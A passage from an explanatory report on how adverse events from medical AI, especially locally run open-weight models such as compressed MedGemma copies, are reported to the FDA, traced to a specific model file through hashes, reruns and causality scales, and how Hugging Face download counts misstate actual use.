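Manufacturers aren't always reliable reporters either. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 71% arrived within 30 days of the date the company said it had learned of the event, 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days. The remaining 15% or so had missing or invalid dates. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half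 of all late reports, so the problem seems to be concentrated in a few companies.

FDA has also let some companies combine many events in one report. According to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, the agency said in 2019 that it had ended a programme of quarterly summaries, but it kept allowing summaries through unpublished exemptions. Kenner describes a 2026 study in *The BMJ* that found 38% of the summary reports gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, so anyone counting events would have missed nearly 12,000.

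### FDA's new database and what has happened to MAUDE

FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Adverse Events Centralized*. The agency had been spending roughly $37 million a year to handle about 6 million annual reports in seven databases, according to its announcement. AEMS first covered medicines, vaccines, cosmetics and animal products. Devices, food and tobacco were due to be added by the end of May.

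Device reports took longer to move. In *eMDR System Enhancements*, a notice to companies that file device reports electronically, FDA scheduled the move for 27 July 2026, after an outage of several days. It is unclear whether FDA has finished it. FDA's *MDR Data Files* still describes the transfer of MAUDE's data as due "in 2026", and *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's list of device news, contains no notice between August and 25 November that MAUDE has closed. For now, it is safest to search both databases for reports on a device.

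AEMS makes reports easier to search. According to Morgan Lewis, MAUDE's search covers the last ten years and has no charts, while AEMS has device reports from as early as 1986 and can chart them. Merging drug and device reports could help with AI in particular, because a model's mistake often reaches the patient through a drug. One report might describe a wrong dose while another describes the software that suggested it, and a reviewer is more likely to connect the two if they are in the same system.

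But Morgan Lewis also notes that AEMS leaves the reporting duties unchanged. A better database can't display reports that nobody has to write.

### What FDA's reports on AI devices contain

FDA's reports on AI devices are the best available test of how well this system handles AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched devices on FDA's AI list that were cleared between 2010 and 2023 to reports in MAUDE, yielding 823 devices and 943 reports over 14 years. FDA now receives more than 2 million device reports every year.

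Two products account for most of the 943 reports. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes has 319, mostly for naming the wrong microbe, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor has 275, mostly for incorrect readings. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table suggests a lower share for AI devices. It groups the reports by product type, and the four largest types have 776 reports, or 82%, so no four devices can account for more than that. On either figure, most AI devices have few reports or none.

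That doesn't make the two products dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the makers may be more diligent about reporting than others, and that the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device. Some of the "malfunctions" were user errors, such as an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients' heart rhythms remotely had only two reports, both of failures to send an emergency alert. Those two reports may matter more than 200 reports of unusual glucose readings.

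The reports leave out much of what an investigator would need:

| Information missing | Reports on AI devices | All device reports |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The first row looks worse than it is. In FDA's data files, the location belongs to a section of the form that manufacturers generally leave empty, and manufacturers write nearly all the reports, so a blank doesn't mean that nobody knew where the patient was. But the blanks prevent outside researchers from telling whether a model fails more often in emergency departments than in clinics, which is a basic question about a model trained on one kind of patient and used on another.

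The categories assigned to reports are also unreliable. Two of the 943 reports are categorized as deaths. Both involve the glucose monitor, and neither describes an apparent link between the device and the death. In another case, HeartFlow's heart scan analysis missed a patient's disease, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury and then traced the mistake to one of its human analysts. Across MAUDE as a whole, however, companies often label deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive.

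The most fundamental problem is that a single case may not show that a device is wrong, even if everyone fills in the form perfectly. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may be working properly, since 20 out of every 100 such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, and none of the 70 healthy patients' doctors could have known that from one case. Babic and colleagues conclude that a system built on individual reports will miss this kind of error.

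Individual reports can reveal some errors of open models but not others. Any pharmacist who sees a dose ten times too high will recognize the error and can report it. But if a model misses 15% of tuberculosis cases when it should miss 8%, each miss looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and no single doctor would report it. Finding the problem requires testing the model or comparing many patients' results.

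Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send FDA a quarterly update when they change a model's training data or when the patients it serves change significantly. They also suggest that labels state which patients the maker tested the device on. Quarterly updates would suit an app maker, but nobody is there to write one for a copy on a doctor's laptop. Labels would work much better for open models, because a releaser can describe the test population on the model card, and users can copy the card along with the model file.

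A newer count suggests that little has improved. For *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health searched for reports and recalls involving stand-alone AI software. FDA had by then authorised just over 1,500 AI devices of all kinds. The search found no reports or recalls for ten categories of software covering 244 devices, including 83 that flag urgent scans and 32 that look for signs of cancer.

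Hardian Health concludes that there are few reports because neither users nor manufacturers report the errors. It rules out a lack of use because American radiologists say they use the products, and a lack of failures because even software that is right 95% of the time is wrong for one patient in 20. Hardian Health sells advice on regulation, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but its reasoning is convincing. Its explanation also fits the few makers with many reports. HeartFlow reviews its own results regularly and has 137 reports in its category with no recalls, which suggests that the number of reports depends more on how hard a company looks for errors than on how often its product fails.

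### AI incident databases and confidential hospital reports

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures of every kind, including those involving systems with no manufacturer or medical purpose. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which is public, started in 2020 and has well over 1,000 incidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and volunteer editors decide what to include. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans the news for AI incidents.

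Both rely mainly on published accounts, so they record dramatic harms well but undercount routine ones. News outlets will report that a chatbot gave a teenager lethal advice, but not that a nurse caught a wrong dose at the bedside. Their records also tend to name a well-known company or product, but rarely the model version.

In 2025, doctors in the United States described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors could describe his symptoms and blood tests in detail, but they never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked it a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, might have had a record of the conversation, but if the man had used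 an open model on his phone and then deleted the app, no copy would remain.

Hospitals have their own incident systems, where staff record errors and near misses. US hospitals can share these reports with patient safety organisations, which analyse them. A 2005 law keeps the shared reports confidential and largely out of court. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals use such confidential channels for AI safety events too.

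Confidential incident reporting suits open models well in some respects. A nurse can report that "the AI summary left out the patient's penicillin allergy" without knowing who made the model or whether it counts as a device. The hospital's IT staff can then look up what was running on the ward. Confidentiality encourages the nurse to report, but it also means that the model's releaser normally hears nothing, and neither does another hospital that runs the same file but works with a different safety organisation. Hospitals must still make any device reports the law requires.

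FDA has a smaller scheme, MedSun, that avoids part of this problem. It is a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that report device problems to the agency through a secure website and help it understand them (FDA, 2026). A network like this could ask its members specifically about locally run models, which would produce better information than waiting for volunteers. It would still cover only institutions, not doctors or patients acting alone.

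Even inside a hospital, staff may not recognise a model's mistake. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a medical note. If a scribe invents a detail and the doctor doesn't correct it, later notes may repeat it. A colleague who finds a false allergy in the record a year later has no way to tell whether it came from a model, a doctor or the patient.

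### Why an absence of reports means little

Gaur's test of MedGemma on a tuberculosis patient's X-ray revealed an error without harming anyone. Documenting harm to a patient from an open model takes more steps. Someone has to notice the harm, know that a model played a part, know which model it was, and record this where others can read it.

A rough calculation shows how few cases regulators might hear about. Suppose open models seriously harm 1,000 patients in a year, and somebody recognises the model's part in one case out of ten, or 100 cases. If those people report at the 6% rate that Hazell and Shakir's median implies for medicines, regulators receive six reports. If half of those name the model, three are left, and each might be about a different model. The one in ten and the half are guesses, and the true figures could be higher in a well-run hospital and are probably lower when patients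 use a model on their own phones.

A regulator that receives no reports about a model can't distinguish a safe model from one that has harmed hundreds of people. Even for ordinary devices, FDA warns in its *Device Adverse Event Overview* that reports can't show how common a problem is, because people under-report and nobody records how often they use a device. Most open models today have neither a known place for users to report problems nor anyone who regularly asks users whether something has gone wrong. If they had both, a lack of reports would be better evidence of safety.

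A few alarming reports about a popular model may only reflect how many people use it. A single vivid case also doesn't show that the model is worse than the doctor or search engine it replaced.

### A wrong dose from a doctor's laptop

In a hypothetical case, an American family doctor runs the small version of MedGemma 2 on a laptop, using a compressed copy downloaded from an account that isn't Google's. A patient with a blood clot in the leg and badly damaged kidneys needs enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner. The usual dose is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, but patients with such poor kidney function should get it only once a day. The model outputs the usual dose, and the doctor prescribes it. Four days later the patient is in hospital with serious internal bleeding.

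The doctor works out what happened and wants to report it. No law requires this, and there are several places to send a report.

The easiest route is to send the case to FDA as a drug report. FDA's drug database accepts medication errors as well as side effects, and the report would count as a valid case because it has a patient, a reporter, a drug and a reaction. But the reviewer will see bleeding after too much enoxaparin, a risk known for decades. The form has no field for software that suggested the dose, so the model appears only if the doctor mentions it in the description. FDA has traditionally left these descriptions out of its public drug data, so an outside researcher couldn't find the report by searching for "MedGemma".

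**FDA, as a device report.** MedWatch also takes voluntary reports on devices. The form assumes that a device comes in a box with a label, and the doctor would struggle with several of the fields that FDA lists for its device files:

| Field | What the doctor could enter |
|---|---|
| Brand name | "MedGemma 2", or whatever name the chat program displays |
| Manufacturer | Blank, "Google", or the account that compressed the file |
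| Model number | Perhaps "E4B", the size of the model |
| Lot number | Blank |
| Unique device identifier | Blank |
| FDA clearance number | Blank |
| Product code | Blank, because FDA has never classified the model |
| Device operator | "Physician" |
| Date of the event | The date of the prescription or of the bleeding |
| Description | Everything else, including the question, the answer and the compressed copy |

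Since 2022, FDA has rejected electronic reports from companies if the product code is blank, according to its notice on the electronic system. A voluntary report from a doctor doesn't go through that check. FDA might still decide that a model on a laptop isn't a device, and it is unclear what its staff would then do with the report.

If they keep it, the best label for the problem is probably "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". According to FDA's public data, this was the most common problem code in its device reports between May and September 2026, with 161,618 uses. A search by code would return the laptop's report among many thousands of others. Searching for words in the description is more likely to find it, because MAUDE's simple search finds any word in a report. The doctor can help by copying the model's full name into the description exactly as it appears in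 the file name.

The doctor could write to Google, which released the model, or post on the model's Hugging Face discussion page. This is probably the fastest way to reach someone who can rerun the question. A public post mustn't contain anything that identifies the patient, and it may end up on the page of the person who compressed the file, who has no obligation to pass it on. Google's engineers might also find that the original model answers correctly, in which case compression may have introduced the error.

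A small practice may not belong to a patient safety organisation. The AI Incident Database would be more likely to include a case after a journal or newspaper had described it, which could take months.

The doctor can help most by filing both FDA reports, mentioning each in the other, and sending the technical details to Google and to the account that supplied the file. This takes an evening of unpaid work and requires the doctor to document their own mistake. FDA removes the reporter's identity before it publishes a report, which helps a little, but a patient's lawyer might still ask what the doctor knew and when.

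Someone else is more likely to file the report. The hospital doctor who treats the bleeding sees a patient with failing kidneys on twice the recommended daily dose, and may reasonably report a prescribing error. That report would be valid and complete in every field, but it wouldn't mention a model.

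## Tracing a harm to a particular model

Anyone who investigates a report like the family doctor's has to establish which model produced the dose and whether that dose caused the bleeding. Drug safety assessors rarely struggle to identify the drug, and they have had decades to develop methods for judging causation. An open-weight model is harder to identify than a drug, but an assessor can run it again, which makes causation partly easier to judge.

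### What identifies a model

The name "MedGemma 2" covers many different files, and even a single file can give different answers depending on the software and instructions around it. To know what produced an answer, an assessor needs most of the following:

| Item | What it tells the assessor |
|---|---|
| File hash | Exactly which file ran, because changing even one weight produces an unrelated hash |
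| Compression level | How precisely the file stores each weight, for example in 4 bits instead of the original 16 |
| Added training | Any fine-tuning, including adapters (small files of extra weights that load beside the main file and leave its hash unchanged) |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that an app puts before every question |
| Retrieved documents | The patient records or guidelines the model had in front of it, as they stood at that moment |
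| Sampling settings | How much randomness the software used in choosing words |
| Software and hardware | The version of the program that ran the model, and the type of processor |

Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, recommend a similar list for published studies of clinical models. They note that the list is easier to complete for open-weight models, because companies that host models often don't disclose exactly which version produced a response.

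Compression needs its own entry because its effects are hard to predict. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), storing the weights in 4 bits lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on questions about Finnish patient records from 72.6% to 66.9%. MedGemma 4B, which Google derived from Gemma 3 4B, fell only from 74.5% to 74.0%. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), compression lowered Gemma 4 12B's accuracy from 55.2% to 48.6% on 325 medical exam questions in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Yet *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports negligible losses on four kinds of biomedical text task.

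The most alarming figures need careful interpretation. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found that Qwen3-8B sorted emergency patients correctly 68.9% of the time at 16 bits and 43.1% at 4 bits, but they seem to have fine-tuned it separately at each precision, so the training may explain part of the gap. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, compared five models. At 8 bits, none lost more than 1.9% of its score on multiple-choice tests. At 4 bits, BioMistral-7B's score on one test fell by 19.7%, from 21.3% to 17.1%, but both scores were below the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions. *MedPsy* (2026), which presents a pair of small medical models, advises against using the smaller one below 4 bits for medicine. An assessor can't tell from these results whether a particular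 compressed copy is faulty.

### Batch numbers, device identifiers and hashes

A drug's batch number identifies packs that a factory made together. In 2008, American investigators traced a wave of severe allergic reactions to contaminated batches of heparin, a blood thinner. The first part of a unique device identifier gives the manufacturer and model, and the second gives production details such as the serial number or, for software, the version. Under EU rules, a manufacturer that changes its software's algorithm needs a new first part, while a minor bug fix changes only the second.

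A file hash has an advantage over both because nobody has to issue it. Anyone who has the file can compute the hash in seconds and compare it with the one Hugging Face displays for each large file. But the hashes of a model and its compressed copy have nothing in common, whereas two batches of heparin carry the same drug name. Someone therefore has to keep a list of which file came from which. Repackaging the same weights in another format also changes the hash, even if the model behaves identically.

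The bigger problem is that somebody must record these details before anything goes wrong. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog, with nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, internal steps such as retrieved documents, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The software opens a record when it calls the model, and staff or other systems can add the patient's outcome later. Four pilots in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States produced more than 3 million records.

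The Swiss pilot shows why such logs are useful. The model, in an intensive care unit in Bern, warned of circulatory and respiratory failure. Its risk estimates fell as a patient's latest laboratory results got older, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside could have seen that pattern. But all four pilots took place in institutions. A chat program on a doctor's laptop may save the conversation, but nobody requires it to, and the doctor can delete it with one click.

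### Recognising a model without a log

If nobody recorded the hash, an assessor can try to recognise the model. The researchers behind *AdaptPrint* (2026) define a fingerprint as a signature that comes from the model's own characteristics, such as its weights or its habits in answering, and a watermark as a mark that someone deliberately adds to its output. (Researchers also use "fingerprint" for a secret question and answer that a releaser trains into a model.)

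An assessor who has the model file can compare the model's weights, or the intermediate values it computes, with those of possible parent models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes such methods as reliable, and methods that use only a model's answers as less reliable, because answers vary between runs. Heavy fine-tuning can still make the parent harder to identify. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), two weight-based methods found much lower similarity between Llama 2 and some of its fine-tuned derivatives, while the paper's new method still found an almost perfect match.

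Planted fingerprints have a mixed record:

- In the tests for *KinGuard* (2026), two rounds of light fine-tuning completely erased one older type, and merging quickly erased two. The researchers' own type survived both.
- In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their fingerprint after compression, and also after further training on a set of medical conversations.
- In *SIF* (2026), which covers models that read images, the fingerprint matched 89% of the time at 8 bits but only 49% at 4 bits. That was still the best of the methods compared.

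In all three cases the researchers were testing their own invention against older rivals, so some optimism is likely.

Watermarks work on the text itself. In the most common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division at each step, and the model slightly favours green ones. Ordinary text would be about half green. Someone with the key counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and calculates

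z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

A text of 200 tokens with 130 green ones scores 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. But a dose instruction might be only 15 tokens long, and even if every one were green it would score 3.9, just under the commonly used threshold of 4. In practice it would score much lower, because there are few other ways to word an instruction like "1 mg/kg every 12 hours".

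A company that hosts a model can add the watermark while the text is being written. With open weights, the user could delete that step, so the releaser has to build the preference for green tokens into the weights. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), such watermarks survived compression and the removal of some weights, but further training gradually removed them. Merging damaged some types more than others, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) offers a version that withstands it better. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that after a model is trained further to follow instructions, the watermark can remain strong in general text but fade in answers to instructions, which are what a clinician reads. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that both kinds of mark are harder to sustain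 in open weights than in hosted models.

A watermark that survives compression could show that some version of a model wrote the answer, but it couldn't distinguish the original from a faulty 4-bit copy, because both would carry the same mark. *FLIPS* (2026) attempts to distinguish individual instances by their answers, a task on which nobody had evaluated the closest earlier method. For now, fingerprints and watermarks can suggest a model's family, but only the hash identifies the file.

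### How drug assessors judge cause

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, turns the judgement about a drug into ten questions. "Don't know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
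| Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find the drug at toxic levels? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it get worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

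A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful.

The other common method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase. It has no points. The assessor chooses one of six categories:

- **Certain:** the timing fits, no other disease or drug explains the reaction, it improves after the patient stops the drug, and it returns on restarting, if a restart is necessary to settle the matter.
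- **Probable:** the timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and it improves after stopping.
- **Possible:** the timing fits, but another disease or drug could also explain it.
- **Unlikely:** the timing fits poorly and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional:** the assessor is waiting for more data.
- **Unassessable:** the information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it.

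Restarting the drug is the most informative step, because it comes close to an experiment on one patient. It is also the step doctors most often have to avoid, since nobody would give a second overdose of enoxaparin to someone who has just bled. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) required a positive restart for the "certain" category and found one in only 0.4% of the nearly 1.5 million cases in the FDA's drug database for 2024.

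Reports usually lack much other information too. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), human assessors applied the Naranjo scale to 723 FDA reports. The questions about toxic levels, dose changes and earlier reactions scored 0 in every report, and 99% of reports scored 0 on timing because the dates of treatment were missing. The average total was 2.5, or "possible". Experts also do not always agree at first. Ha and colleagues' three assessors missed their target for agreement on a first set of practice cases, and reached it only after discussing how to read the criteria.

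Both methods start from a drug that the patient took. A model's advice adds earlier steps, because the model suggests a dose and the doctor prescribes it before the drug harms the patient. The Naranjo scale covers only the last step, from the drug to the harm.

### Running the model again

An assessor who has the model file, the question and the settings can ask the same question a hundred times, without harming anyone, and count how often the wrong dose comes back. They can then change one component and repeat the test. If the error disappears when the original file replaces the compressed one, and nothing else has changed, compression or something that came with it is responsible. The same method works for a system prompt, an adapter or a retrieved laboratory result.

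Investigators can rarely trace a harm to a particular hosted model. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, had models judge whether FDA documents on blood glucose meters met particular requirements. Suzuki sent the same 70 requests to each of 14 hosted services five times a day for two days, using the least random settings each service accepted. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent verdicts within each day but changed one or two of them overnight, although its model name stayed the same. Suzuki also ran Gemma 4 31B on a private server set up for exact repetition. Across 700 answers, it repeated its answer to each request character for character.

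That result depended on the special setting. With it turned off and eight requests arriving at a time, the same Gemma model varied its text on 58 of the 70 requests and its verdict on five. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that carry out tasks in patient records, which repeated themselves exactly when running alone but not always on a shared server. In this respect, a harm is easier to investigate if the model ran on a doctor's laptop than if it ran on a busy hospital system.

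Running a model on a different machine can also change its answer. Processors round their arithmetic, and the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may differ. When Suzuki moved the pipeline to a different type of processor, 30 of 650 verdicts changed even though the prompts were identical. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Four small medical models answered 91 questions on childhood hormone disorders on two machines with different processors and supporting software. The models' answers on the two machines matched only 45% to 75% of the time, though their accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points. These models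 reasoned at length and got only about a third of the questions right, so they probably had more chances to diverge.

An assessor should start with the original machine if possible. More precise arithmetic also reduces the differences in output between machines, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), but the doctor's system wasn't using it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that changing the precision can itself change the answer.

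Most chat programs also deliberately choose each word partly by chance, so a single rerun proves little either way. If a model gives the right dose in all of n runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), or about 6% after 50 runs. The assessor also has to compare doses rather than wording. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), models almost always reworded their answers from run to run, while an automatic measure of how similar their meanings were stayed at 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1. But "once a day" and "twice a day" would also score as very similar on such a measure.

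An assessor needs a log to establish what a model did in a particular case, because rerunning the model shows only what it tends to do. If the conversation is gone, the assessor has to rely on the doctor's memory of the question, and small changes in phrasing can alter the answer. The case is even harder to reconstruct if the model searched the patient's record, because the record may have changed since then.

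Privacy rules may also prevent the doctor from sending the full question to an outside assessor. Removing names and dates helps, but a model may answer the edited question differently. Because the weights are open, the assessor can instead send the test files to the clinic and have its staff run them on the original question.

Even a perfect rerun of the model can't show what the doctor would have done without it. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, which researchers call automation bias, and Patil and colleagues note that a clinician with a model can do worse than the model alone. The best evidence is a record of what the doctor planned before consulting the model. Few doctors write that down, so assessors mostly rely on the timing, the doctor's account and the doctor's usual prescribing habits.

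### From complaint to verdict

Suppose an assessor at a drug safety centre takes on the enoxaparin case. The doctor has kept the laptop as it was, with the model file, the chat program and the saved conversation. The test results below are invented, but an assessor could follow these steps today.

She first computes the file's hash. The hash matches none of Google's files, but matches a 4-bit copy of the small MedGemma 2 on another account's Hugging Face page. The saved conversation includes the patient's weight and kidney result, and the model's answer recommends the 12-hourly dose instead of the once-daily one.

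She then repeats the question 50 times for each test. The uncompressed file is too big for the laptop, so after the first test she moves to a larger machine and checks that the move makes no real difference.

| Test | Wrong dose in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| The doctor's file and settings, on the laptop | 41 |
| The same, on the larger machine | 42 |
| The doctor's file without the chat program's system prompt | 40 |
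| Google's uncompressed file | 1 |
| Google's file, which she compresses to 8 bits | 2 |
| Google's file, which she compresses to 4 bits | 39 |

The last test matters because whoever uploaded the copy might also have retrained it. Her own 4-bit version makes the same mistake almost as often, so compression alone is enough to explain it. On the larger machine, the error rate is 84% for the doctor's file and 2% for Google's, so the original would have avoided roughly (0.84 − 0.02) / 0.84, or 98%, of the copy's errors. The compressed copy seems to ignore the patient's kidney result, because when she changes it to normal, both files recommend the 12-hourly dose, which is then correct.

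Next she scores the bleeding on the Naranjo scale. Bleeding is a known effect of enoxaparin (1 point) and began after the first injection (2). It stopped when the hospital withdrew the drug and gave a partial antidote (1). A blood test found the drug at a toxic level (1), and a scan confirmed the bleeding (1). Failing kidneys also impair clotting, so she answers "don't know" on other causes (0). The total is 6, which the scale rates as "probable". Ruling out other causes would have raised it to 8, which is also "probable".

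The scale is used to judge whether enoxaparin caused the bleeding, but the correct dose sometimes causes bleeding too. So her main evidence that the doubled dose was responsible is the blood test.

The doctor probably relied on the model. The program logged the answer at 10:42, and the doctor sent the prescription at 10:44. The doctor says they would have looked up the dose without the model, and their earlier prescriptions for patients with kidney disease were correct. They also knew the kidney result, because they had typed it in, and could have checked the drug's label.

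She concludes that this file certainly produced the advice, that compression very probably caused the error, that the doctor probably followed the advice, and that the excess dose probably caused the bleeding. She lists the missed check as a contributing cause and gives the file's hash so others can tell whether they have the same copy.

If the doctor had deleted the chat program and its files before anyone complained, she could still have scored the bleeding as a probable effect of enoxaparin, but she could not have shown that a compressed model had recommended the dose.

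## Estimating use and finding patterns in reports

After tracing an overdose to a compressed file, an assessor needs to know whether the same file has harmed anyone else. Two hundred overdoses would be alarming if doctors had used the model on 10,000 patients, but much less so if they had used it on 10 million. A product's exposure is the number of patients it has been used on. Drug regulators estimate exposure from sales and prescriptions. For an open model, the closest equivalent to a sales figure is the download count on its hub page, which is a much worse guide to exposure.

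### What counts as a download

Hugging Face counts a model's downloads by counting requests for one type of file, usually a small settings file called config.json, according to its *Models Download Stats*. A model is a folder of files, so counting every file would count one download many times. Each request adds one to the count, even if the computer never downloads the model's weights. The count also includes requests for only the file's details, which common loading software sends to check whether the copy on disk is up to date. A program that restarts every hour and checks each time therefore adds about 720 "downloads" a month without fetching the model again.

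How the hub counts downloads depends on the file format. For GGUF, a common format for running compressed models on laptops, it counts every file, so someone who copies a whole page offering ten levels of compression adds ten downloads. The count can also miss real use. A forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* explains that the hub counts nothing if software fetches the weights without requesting a file on the watch list.

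Much of the download traffic comes from automated systems that are not used in patient care. For example, automated tests of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, download a small Meta model called OPT-125M. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a case of many downloads with minimal actual use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) adds that bots and repeated fetches inflate download counts most for small models, the kind that run on phones and clinic laptops. Hugging Face also publishes figures on coding agents, which now search its hub and use its models on behalf of programmers.

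Lambert and Brand also describe how download counts can understate use. An organisation that copies a model to its own machines may count as one download however many people use it. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users download from other hubs, such as ModelScope in China. Suppose a hospital downloads MedGemma 2 once and asks it 2,000 questions a day, while a software company's test system downloads it 200 times a day. After a month, the hospital has added one download and the software company 6,000.

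Even the all-time download count is unreliable. A user who took daily readings found that the count for one Qwen model fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days in June 2026 (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*). Hugging Face's staff replied that this was a known issue. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite, a researcher at the company, advises people who study the hub to allow for this kind of variation when they present results.

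Releasers can buy better data from Hugging Face, whose *Publisher Analytics* offers an add-on to the company's most expensive plan. The add-on lists every request for an organisation's models, with the country and a scrambled code for the user or internet address. With these logs, Google could count the distinct accounts that fetched MedGemma 2 in Kenya last month but, as with its list of registered users, couldn't tell who was behind each account.

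### The claim of 340 million OpenMed downloads

According to one disputed claim, OpenMed's models have had 340 million downloads. That would put a project started by one developer among the most popular publishers of AI models. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face, reported 418 million downloads for Google in 2026 and 227 million for Meta. Lambert and Brand counted 476 million for all of Meta's Llama models from November 2023 to March 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025, so 340 million downloads would average about 26 per user.

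In *OpenMed*, Panahi put total downloads in the millions after the project's first six months, when it had just over 380 models. It now has 2,269, so the claim implies an average of 150,000 downloads per model. On OpenMed's hub page, the download figures beside 18 of the models range from 14 to 156,000, and half are below about 3,000. The page doesn't state the period, but the hub's lists normally show the last 30 days. If these figures do too, the 18 models together had about 297,000 downloads in a month, and one model accounted for more than half of them.

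If all 2,269 models averaged as many downloads as those 18, OpenMed would reach 340 million in about nine months. The true average is probably lower, because the page features some of the project's most popular models. The claim could still be accurate as a count of requests, since a hospital or company may load several of OpenMed's small models at once. About 3,900 servers, each checking ten models once an hour, would produce 340 million requests in a year. Some of those servers might process thousands of patient records a day and others only test data.

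No evidence supports treating 340 million as a count of people or patients. An error rate calculated with it would be meaningless and would probably make the models look much safer than they are.

### How derivatives spread

A count for one page also misses the model's derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, took a snapshot of all 1.86 million public models on Hugging Face and linked derivatives to their parents using the labels that uploaders attach. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, 13 by compression and five by fine-tuning. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, so the other 128 models all descended from two that IBM hadn't necessarily checked. A fault introduced in either of them could have spread to dozens of models.

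The information that comes with a model tends to shrink as developers adapt the model. A third of the models had no model card, and Laufer and colleagues found that cards became shorter and were more often generated automatically from parent to child. Licences also shifted from restrictive to permissive, sometimes against the parent's terms. A clinic could therefore download a derivative of MedGemma whose page mentions neither the tests Google ran nor the terms that still apply.

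Counts of the models derived from a whole family are large but uncertain. Constellation Research quoted an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba told Fortune that Qwen had more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand exclude copies that were merely repackaged to run on laptops, because these would far outnumber the new models they want to count. That makes sense for measuring innovation, but a safety monitor needs to count those copies most, because the compression involved can introduce errors by itself.

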